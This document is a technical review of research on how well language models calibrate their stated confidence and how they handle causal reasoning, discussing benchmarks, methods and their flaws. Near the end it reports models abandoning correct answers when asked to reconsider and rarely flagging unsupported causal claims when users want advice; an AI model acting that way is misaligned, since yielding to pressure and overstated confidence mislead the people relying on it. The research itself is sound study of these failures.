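Matta and colleagues compared the three methods on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, using 1,500 short factual questions. The last row of the table shows the sum of the confidences in all the different answers the model gave to a question. Only one of those answers can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1.

| | Token probabilities | Verbal | Sampling |
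|---|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.596 | 0.559 | 0.825 |
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 4.132 | 5.055 | 0 |

Token-based and verbal confidence were close to 100 percent for most answers, right or wrong. A model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so an error of 0.778 is about what such a model would get if it were right 22 percent of the time. The verbal confidences in rival answers added up to about 6 on average. Sampling always gets a perfect result in the last row because its confidences are shares of a whole, which add up to 1.

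Confidence estimated by sampling is sometimes less well calibrated than verbal confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Their sampling method had a lower calibration error than verbal confidence in only five of the nine comparisons. On science questions it did worse with all three models, and with Gemma 2 its error was 44 percent, compared with 15 percent for verbal confidence.

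Verbal confidence and sampling both became less reliable when a user objected to the answer. After a user tried to talk Llama 3.1 8B out of its answers to trivia questions, the calibration error rose from 22 to 42 percent for verbal confidence and from 20 to 28 percent for sampling.

A model may contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence leaves out. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that the small model Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence 97.7 percent of the time, and that its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. The AUROC was 0.701 for a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens, and 0.805 for a simple classifier that Cacioli trained on the model's internal activations.

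Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggest that asking a poorly informed model about a claim makes it more inclined to accept the claim. If a model doesn't know when Kang Ji-hwan was born, it may give 60 percent confidence to 1980 and, in another session, 60 percent to 1990. They had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, and its total confidence across the ten answers tended to be higher for questions it had answered wrongly.

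Their remedy divides each confidence by the total if the total exceeds 1, which lowers 60 percent to 50 percent in this example. It then averages the result with sampling-based confidence. With ten requests per question, this method was better calibrated than sampling alone with a hundred. The combination may help because its two parts measure different things. Qwen3-8B's most likely answer was also the one it rated highest for only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

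### Certainty and coherence

A model that always gives a confidence of 1 passes many coherence tests automatically. If a question has two steps, the confidence in the whole should be the product of the confidences in the steps, and 1 = 1 × 1. A statement can't be more probable than its consequences, and this rule holds when the confidence in both is 1. Rewording a question also leaves the confidence at 1. In Matta and colleagues' tests, verbal confidence missed the product rule by 0.060 on average, compared with 0.257 for sampling. Rewording changed verbal confidence by 0.025 and sampling confidence by 0.163. The test in the table does detect constant certainty, because it adds up the confidences in rival answers.

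Matta and colleagues conclude that sampling reveals real incoherence in the model. On 31 percent of two-step questions, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone when given the correct answer to the first. They consider this impossible for coherent probabilities because the second step alone is strictly easier than the whole question.

But a coherent model can do this when it is confident in a wrong first step. Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. The model gives a 95 percent probability that the director is Kim, and it is certain that Kim was born in Oslo. It gives the other 5 percent to Lee and can only guess Lee's birthplace, with Rome the most likely at 40 percent. Its confidence in "Oslo" is therefore at least 95 percent. If the tester then reveals, correctly, that the director is Lee, the model's best answer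 becomes Rome, at 40 percent. The test counts this as a violation, even though both numbers come from a single probability distribution and nobody could make a Dutch book against the model.

Their rule would be valid if the first number were the probability of getting both steps right. But they measure the model's confidence in its final answer, whichever first step led to it. The product test has the same flaw, since it would require a confidence of 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 in this example. A fair test could use only questions on which the model reliably gets the first step right. It could also add up the probabilities of all the routes to the final answer, as Potash did with the careful and careless newspapers.

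Random variation between repeated answers can also produce apparent violations. If the model's true confidence is 0.7 in both tasks, estimates based on 16 answers per task will be higher for the whole question about 42 percent of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that violations are not sampling noise because they increase with more samples, but their supporting figures are for reworded questions. An appendix also describes the question pairs differently, as the whole question and its first step. The 31 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the model's beliefs are incoherent.

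### How well calibrated recent models are

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tests verbal confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its 200 private four-option questions are divided equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known texts and unknowable facts. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the Brier score divided by that of the best constant forecaster.

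| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Relative Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.72 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 1.03 |
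| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 1.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but more of Gemini's score comes from accuracy. The human tester does best in the last column, but this was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than they would have got by guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated a confidence of either about 25 percent or more than 80 percent for nearly all its answers. It was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions and severely overconfident on the spatial puzzles and exact words.

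Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to their analyses before seeing the results. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on the lifespan task, LifeEval, and five other sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88 percent, but their average accuracy was 79 percent. The models tended to be overconfident on hard logic questions, while all except the smallest were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. LifeEval alone showed the same hard–easy effect.

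Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, produces much larger errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues noted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most models had calibration errors above 70 percent on it. Some of this error came from flaws in the exam. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40 to 48 percent and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49 percent. On the corrected questions alone, its calibration error fell from 74 to 45 percent. In all four cases, accuracy and calibration error add up to between 93 and 97 percent, as expected if the model states about that much confidence in nearly every answer.

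More recent models can also be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six companies, found that the models routinely stated 90 to 100 percent confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5 used a wider range.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model estimate its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 62 percent and none was below 50, but the model resolved only nine, or 10 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 percent. The estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 3 of the 8 conjectures it rated between 80 and 89 percent, and 2 of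 the 42 it rated below 60.

Forecasting questions have the advantage that nobody knew the answers when the training data were written. Nel's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced KalshiBench, with 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh. The event in question happened 40 percent of the time, so a forecaster who always says 40 percent gets a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at about 0.226. GPT-5.2-XHigh scored about 0.43.

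Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports Brier scores from 2024 of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.136 for the best model without access to the crowd's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) later described its system as indistinguishable from superforecasters.

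These scores don't establish calibration. As *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) explains, a forecaster who separates likely from unlikely events well can get a good Brier score despite being overconfident. For example, someone who always says 95 or 5 percent, and picks the right side 85 percent of the time, scores 0.1375. Every forecast is 10 points too extreme, but the score is close to the best model's result in 2024.

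### Where overconfidence may come from

Researchers often blame poor calibration on post-training, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer. According to Matta and colleagues, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that this training made the model less well calibrated than its base version. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may prefer confident answers, in which case the training would reward models for sounding confident.

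Matta and colleagues' own comparison is less clear. They compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a version that had received further training of this kind. Nemotron had a slightly lower calibration error with sampling (0.325 versus 0.365), but its AUROC was also lower (0.498 versus 0.591). The original Llama had already been post-trained, so this isn't a comparison with a base model. They label this model Llama 3.1, but the figures match those for Llama 3.3 in their full results, so the two models may differ in other ways too.

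A second explanation is that grading rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, an influential programming benchmark, counts only accuracy, so a wrong solution and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so it is better than admitting uncertainty. Developers who select models by such scores will favour models that guess. If the benchmark deducted one point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent.

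This is a better explanation of why models answer questions they should decline than of why they then state 95 percent confidence, because the grading ignores the stated number. Kalai and colleagues also note that a model that gives only false answers, each with 0 percent confidence, has no calibration error, although a user may well prefer not to see those answers.

When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, the reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its calibration error fell from 34 to 32 percent on mathematics but rose from 47 to 52 percent on other subjects. Qwen3-8B was already badly overconfident before this training, so the experiment shows that rewarding correctness doesn't fix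 overconfidence, but not that it causes it.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), added the Brier score to the reward. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

E[R] = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when the model states c = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The first term rises with p, so the model also gains by finding better answers, whereas the Brier score alone can favour worse ones.

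Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and tested it on eight sets of math questions and eight sets of questions on other subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3 | 34.4 | 71.9 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 65.7 |
| Correctness only | 64.2 | 31.5 | 73.2 | 43.9 | 51.5 | 64.2 |
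| Correctness and Brier score | 65.3 | 14.5 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| The same, after CalibSFT | 67.2 | 8.6 | 86.3 | 45.7 | 18.2 | 71.3 |

Adding the Brier score more than halved the calibration error on mathematics without reducing accuracy. The improvement was smaller on other subjects, where the error was still 31 percent.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the confidences the model gives before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences the model gives, and Qwen3-8B gave one below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of its answers. They prove that the training pressure to give a particular confidence more or less often is proportional to how often the model already gives it. If the model gives a confidence of 30 percent once in a thousand answers, training will increase that frequency very slowly, even where 30 percent would be right. After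 training with the Brier reward, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on one set of mathematical questions than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

They also write that discrimination did not improve during this training, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in AUROC from 71.9 to 82.4 in their results.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on example answers before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence halfway between the share of answers that are right and its own score, which is 100 percent if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 80 percent and the wrong ones 30 percent, so the average confidence is 60 percent, the same as the share of right answers. They then select equal numbers of examples for every level of confidence, so the model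 learns to use the whole scale. This reduced the calibration error after reinforcement learning to 9 percent on mathematics and 18 percent on other subjects.

Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B had a similar problem. Cacioli first trained the model only on questions where its most frequent answer was right, so nearly all the examples had high confidence. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli included the other questions, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model then gave almost all its confidence ratings as either 5 or 95 percent, and its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points. The second attempt wasn't part of the preregistered plan, so it needs replication.

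### Whether reasoning models do better

On LifeEval, reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models. The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The average correlation between stated confidence and true probability was also higher for the reasoning models, at 0.94 compared with 0.48. Claude Haiku 3, one of the chat models, hardly adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the question. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step, so the difference must come from something other than the mere presence of a chain of thought, such as training or size.

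Other results are mixed. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141), but high effort did not improve it further (0.121). Matta and colleagues found that asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its sampling-based calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. But in their main experiment, a reasoning model had a verbal calibration error of 0.778. On KalshiBench, GPT-5.2-XHigh wrote about 2 million tokens, compared with about 138,000 for Claude Opus 4.5, and had the worst calibration of any model tested. Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, but comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

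The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. On LifeEval, a model can use additional reasoning to calculate the probability from what it knows about death rates. Few prediction market questions allow this, and a long argument for one outcome could make the model more certain of it. Varying a single model's reasoning effort on both kinds of question would test this explanation.

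## Testing causal reasoning

A model can give well-calibrated probabilities of recovery for treated and untreated patients and still be wrong about whether a doctor should treat. The probabilities describe recovery among patients given the treatment they actually received, but the doctor needs to know what would happen if a patient's treatment were changed, which depends on what causes what.

### Causal graphs and the three levels

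A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Suppose that doctors treat severely ill patients more often than mildly ill ones, that severe illness makes recovery less likely, and that the treatment affects recovery. The graph then has three arrows: severity → treatment, severity → recovery, and treatment → recovery. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Treated patients tend to be sicker than untreated ones, so simply comparing the two groups' recovery rates mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of severity.

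A mediator lies between cause and effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is the mediator. A collider is a common effect of two variables. If a hospital admits only people with a broken leg or pneumonia, admission is a collider. Every patient without a broken leg has pneumonia, so the two conditions are correlated inside the hospital even if they are unrelated outside it. To find the total effect of a treatment, researchers should compare patients with the same value of the confounder, but doing the same with a mediator or a collider can give the wrong answer.

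The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. In the table, X is the treatment and Y is recovery.

| Level | Quantity | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(Y given X = x) | How many of the treated patients recover? |
| Intervention | P(Y given do(X = x)) | How many would recover if everyone got the treatment? |
| Counterfactual | P(Yₓ given X = x′, Y = y′) | Would this patient, who recovered after treatment, have recovered without it? |

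The expression do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside. In the graph, this removes every arrow pointing into X, because severity no longer influences who gets the treatment. Yₓ is the outcome a patient would have had with treatment x, whatever treatment the patient actually got.

### One example at all three levels

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill. Doctors treat 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50 percent recover with treatment and 40 percent without it. Among mild cases, the figures are 90 and 80 percent.

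| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 points among patients with severe and non-severe cases alike, but untreated patients recover more often overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because 80 percent of the treated patients have severe cases, compared with 20 percent of the untreated ones.

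If severity is the only confounder, the effect of an intervention follows from weighting each group by its share of all patients:

P(recovery given do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery given do(untreated)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

The observed recovery rate for treated patients weights the same recovery rates differently: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. A model that compares 58 percent with 72 percent to decide whether to treat is using an association to answer a question about intervention. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) calls this mistake "rung collapse".

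The third level asks what share of patients would recover only if treated. Call this share a, and let b be the share who would recover only if untreated. Patients who would recover either way count in both the 70 and the 60 percent, so

a − b = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10

Since b can't be negative, a is at least 10 percent. It is at most 40 percent, because everyone in this group is among the 40 percent of patients who would not recover without treatment. A model therefore contradicts itself if it answers 70 and 60 percent to the intervention questions and 5 percent to this one, since b would have to be −5 percent.

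The recovery rates within each group narrow the range further. The same reasoning gives 10 to 50 percent for severe patients and 10 to 20 percent for mild ones, which averages to 10 to 35 percent overall. An answer of 38 percent is consistent with the two overall figures, but not once the group rates are included.

No experiment of this kind can narrow the range to one number. If the treatment rescues 10 percent of patients and harms nobody, a trial will find that 70 percent recover with it and 60 percent without it. If it rescues 35 percent and prevents recovery in another 25 percent, the trial will find the same rates, even within each severity group. Chang and Geng cite a general theorem that data from a lower level can't settle questions at a higher one.

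This check needs only the model's answers, obtained in separate conversations, and works like the tests of probabilistic coherence. In a related test on 50 mathematical questions, *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) estimated from each model's answers how often a condition was necessary or sufficient for a result. Its "inconsistency rates" compare these estimates with the true values, so they measure accuracy as well as consistency. OpenAI's o1 did best.

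### Questions built from formal models

Jin and colleagues published two benchmarks in 2023 that take their correct answers from formal causal models. The first, CLadder, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions at all three levels. Its generator starts with a structural causal model, which is a causal graph plus a formula for each variable based on its direct causes and chance. The generator then calculates the answer from this model and turns the problem into a short story.

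In one question, patients take all their assigned drugs 18 percent of the time if a doctor has not assigned them the treatment, and 59 percent of the time if a doctor has. Their chance of freckles is 30 percent without the assignment and 29 percent with it. Does taking the drugs increase the chance of freckles? Assuming that the assignment affects freckles only through the drugs, one can divide one change by the other:

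(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) = −0.024

Taking the drugs lowers the chance of freckles by about 2.4 percentage points, so the answer is no. The calculation works even if something unobserved influences both drug-taking and freckles, as long as it doesn't influence the assignment.

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) gives the first results as 62 percent for GPT-4 and 44 percent for LLaMA-1, where random guessing would score 50 percent. Current models do far better. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5 percent with medium reasoning effort, although its scores ranged from about 70 to 99 percent across question types.

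According to the same study, a high score may not reflect causal reasoning. The study found three places where CLadder's generator makes answers predictable, giving models shortcuts. It also removed information from the questions until nobody could calculate the answers. A model that still does better than chance on these questions must be using something other than the calculation.

Jin and colleagues' second benchmark, Corr2Cause, tests whether a model can infer what a set of correlations implies about causal structure. In CLadder, by contrast, the model is given the structure and has to work out an effect. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes more than 200,000 Corr2Cause items, in which a causal claim counts as valid only if the stated correlations determine it.

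For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden common causes and no effects that happen to cancel out, only one graph fits, A → C ← B, so "A causes C" is a valid conclusion. Now suppose all three are correlated, but A and B become independent once C is held fixed. Three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B, and A ← C → B. "C causes B" is true in the first and third but false in the second, so it isn't valid.

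*Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that in the first tests, all 17 models scored close to random guessing, with GPT-4 only slightly above it. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the claims a model accepts that are valid) and recall (the share of valid claims that it accepts). Some older models answered "no causation" almost every time and got an F1 well under 5 percent.

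Training on examples from Corr2Cause raised the F1 of RoBERTa-Large, a small language model, to 95 percent. But *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that models trained this way fail when someone relabels the variables. Swapping the names A and B throughout a question doesn't change its logic, so the high score must depend partly on patterns specific to the training set.

Newer benchmarks have agents work on causal problems themselves, which seems to be harder for some models. *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents on data analysis. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in one comparison, with a pass rate of 96.1 percent, and fourth in another, with 90.4 percent. Scores were lower in *CausalGame* (2026), where agents play games that require causal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 over 14 scores, while GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort averaged 58.4, about the same as the much smaller GPT-5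 mini.

### Causal questions about a passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels on the same subject matter, using three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages. One passage describes a patient whose blocked artery cut off blood to the heart and went untreated for four hours while the damage grew. The questions ask what caused the lack of blood, what a procedure to reopen the artery would do, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

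Each question has five options, so guessing would get 20 percent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without examples in the prompt.

| Model | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |

Accuracy falls by about 20 points from the first column to the last, in both old and new models. However, the first column doesn't correspond to Pearl's first level, association, which is about how often things occur together. To answer METER's first question, a model has to find a cause that the passage describes, often with a word like "because". Accuracy may be highest in the first column simply because the answer is in the text.

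Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answer key for the other two questions based on what it expected to happen, and human annotators checked it. Reasonable expectations can differ, and a model loses points whenever its own differs from the key. With a few example questions in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's score on counterfactuals rose from 73.1 to 77.5 percent, so it may have made some of its errors because it misunderstood what kind of answer was required. Li and colleagues found that models that got the first question wrong had usually picked a true but irrelevant detail, while wrong answers at the higher levels more often contradicted the passage or added something to it.

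### Counterfactuals with a hidden variable

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests called counterfactual really test interventions. If a question states every relevant fact, a model can change one of them and solve it as a new problem. A true counterfactual also requires inferring an unobserved fact from what happened. Pearl's method for answering counterfactuals has three steps: abduction (inferring the hidden facts), intervention (making the change) and prediction (calculating the outcome).

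Vashishtha and colleagues tested all three steps with short computer programs. One program draws a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8 and takes an input x. If x is greater than 15, it returns x + r when r is less than 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the program returned 23 for x = 20, and the model has to work out what the same run would have returned for x = 10. Since 23 is not a multiple of 20, the program must have added, so r is 3 and the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. The intervention version of the question states that r is 3, which leaves only the last calculation. When several hidden numbers fit, the model has to list every possible answer.

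The table shows how often models gave exactly the right set of answers to the counterfactual questions, in percent.

| Model | Simple conditions | Longer conditions | Three hidden numbers | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

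Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 25 to 40 percent from the intervention versions to the counterfactual versions, even for models as strong as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. They attribute this to the abduction step. Some models assumed a convenient value, such as r = 3, and continued, while others became confused by unnecessary case distinctions.

They also count trying every possible value of r as a failure, which seems too strict, since this is a sound way to find the hidden value when there are only seven possibilities. The drop also doesn't establish a weakness in causal reasoning, because the counterfactual version requires more work. A useful control would ask only which r makes the program return 23 for x = 20. If models fail that as often as the counterfactual version, their difficulty lies in solving for an unknown.

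Training can improve the skill considerably. Vashishtha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, shown in the last row, only on programs with simple conditions. It also improved on the other kinds of program and on word problems with a hidden cost, such as an unmentioned service fee. Training on another model's written solutions helped with programs like the training examples, but not with loops or word problems.

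### Reasoning or repetition

Researchers disagree about what correct answers to causal questions show. Yu and Zhou trace the dispute to two papers from 2023. Kıcıman and colleagues took GPT-4's large advantage over smaller models as evidence of an emerging ability to make causal inferences. Zečević and colleagues suggested that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal claims from their training text without reasoning from a causal model. A model trained on many statements that smoking causes cancer can correctly answer a question about smoking and cancer whether or not it reasons from a causal model.

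Yu and Zhou's test, Caliper, tries to separate calculation from recall by replacing meaningful names with placeholders, so that "smoking" becomes X₁ and "cancer" becomes X₂. The numbers and the correct answer stay the same. A model that calculates should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on familiar facts should do worse with the placeholders.

They tested five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and a "frontier" set of nine open models with 70 billion or more. For comparison, they used CRASS and e-CARE, two sets of everyday causal questions. The table shows mean accuracy in percent.

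| Questions | Models | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, association | Five smaller | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| CLadder, intervention | Five smaller | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| CLadder, counterfactual | Five smaller | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| CLadder, intervention | Nine larger | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| CRASS | Nine larger | 91.6 | 62.0 |
| e-CARE | Nine larger | 81.1 | 63.0 |

On intervention questions, the smaller models lost most of their advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell most on stories about familiar causes, by 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking, but rose by 9 points on stories about water. This pattern fits the parrot hypothesis well.

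But Yu and Zhou go too far in claiming that any drop must come from losing familiar words, because their program sometimes produces questions in which even a perfect reasoner would have to guess what a variable means. In the example about freckles, it replaces "freckles" with X₃ in the data but with X₂ in the question, so the question is no longer about the variable in the data. In another example, the data compare people who "drink coffee" with people who don't, but the question is about "X₂ coffee", because the program replaced "drinking" and not "drink".

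The results for CRASS and e-CARE are even weaker evidence about reasoning, because the program replaced every noun and everyday causal questions depend on what the nouns mean. Nobody can tell whether X₁ would have broken if it had fallen on X₂ without knowing that X₁ is a glass and X₂ is a pillow.

Yu and Zhou also point out that the gap disappears on CLadder questions that already use invented words. However, the smaller models already did little better than chance on those questions, and one answered "no" every time, so their accuracy could hardly fall.

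The larger models in Caliper are also a poor guide to the best current ones. The set includes no closed models, and each model had to answer with a single token, so it could not write out even a calculation as short as the one for freckles. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason first, lost only 3.2 points on the intervention questions, though about 20 percent of its answers were unreadable. Prompting also affected scores. With five example questions, Qwen2.5-14B got 72.2 percent of the placeholder questions right, more than the 64.0 percent it got on the original questions without examples.

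GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5 percent on CLadder, which would be hard to explain by memorized facts such as the link between smoking and cancer. The score could still come partly from the shortcuts in CLadder's question generator, so the dispute over the strongest models is now more about familiar question patterns than familiar names. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid such patterns by translating questions into code, changing the code and calculating the new answer. When they added an assumption to CLadder questions that overrode one of the stated facts, the best model in each of the three families they tested lost about 20 percent in accuracy.

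To separate reasoning from repetition, a test needs questions on which they lead to different answers. Adding a second version of the treatment example creates a pair of such questions. In this version, doctors decide whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the third variable is a complication that develops afterwards in 80 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients. Patients with the complication recover at the same rates as severely ill patients in the first version, and those without it recover at the same rates as mildly ill patients.

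Every number in the patient table stays the same, but the arrow between treatment and the third variable now points the other way. The treatment now causes the complication, which makes the complication a mediator that one shouldn't adjust for. The correct comparison is 58 against 72 percent, and the treatment does harm. A model will give the same recommendation in both versions if it repeats claims about the drug from its training data, always adjusts for the third variable, or always compares the raw rates. To get both versions right, it has to take account of the arrow's direction.

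To measure the influence of names, the tester would ask each pair of questions about a familiar drug, an invented one and one known to have the opposite effect. Repeated runs would show how much of any difference is random variation. The questions should also include causal structures that the model wasn't trained on, since RoBERTa-Large's 95 percent on Corr2Cause shows how much training on one kind of question can raise a score. Success on all these tests would be strong evidence that the model isn't merely repeating its training data, though it wouldn't show whether the model uses an internal causal model or some other reliable method.

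### Noticing that a causal claim lacks support

CLadder's questions include all the information needed to answer them. In practice, the information is often incomplete, and the right response is to say that the data are insufficient. If the hospital reports only that 58 percent of treated and 72 percent of untreated patients recovered, nobody can tell whether the treatment helps.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tests models on CausalT3, a set of 454 short cases. It scores separately how often a model accepts valid causal claims, rejects invalid ones and abstains when the case is underdetermined. At the first level, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96 percent of the invalid claims but accepted only 40 percent of the valid ones, while GPT-4-Turbo made no errors on either. Haiku's overall accuracy of 68 percent does not show that its errors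 came mostly from being too sceptical.

Chang also asked models to reconsider their answers to intervention questions, whether or not the answers were right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96.7 to 27.3 percent because it abandoned three quarters of its correct answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 87.8 to 84.5 percent.

In CausalT3, GPT-5.2 rejected only 20 percent of invalid counterfactual claims, while the older GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75 percent. Chang attributes GPT-5.2's low rate to excessive caution, because it answered "conditional", meaning that the case is underdetermined, 92 percent of the time. These figures are inconsistent, because their margins of error imply that each describes 100 answers, and 20 rejections plus 92 answers of "conditional" make 112. In another table, Chang attributes the low rate to the opposite fault, accepting invalid claims. The result therefore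 doesn't establish that newer models are worse at counterfactuals.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, examined how a model's caution about causal claims depends on how a user asks. Six scenarios described a correlation between adopting AI and a business result, such as a 15 percent reduction in labour costs at firms that use AI. The data in each couldn't show that AI was the cause. One prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationship, and the other asked for management advice. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

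| Model | Academic prompt | Advice prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% |

Of the 35 cautious answers to the advice prompts, 34 came from the one scenario in which the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or an argument to use in a meeting, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", 71 to 100 percent of the incautious answers became cautious, depending on the model.

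The models can evidently recognise confounding in these cases, but they rarely raise it unprompted. The high scores came after the academic prompt or the request to reconsider, both of which told the models to think about causes. The exact percentages are less certain, because all six scenarios concern AI in business and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the grades by hand, all for one model, and agreed with 90 percent of them.

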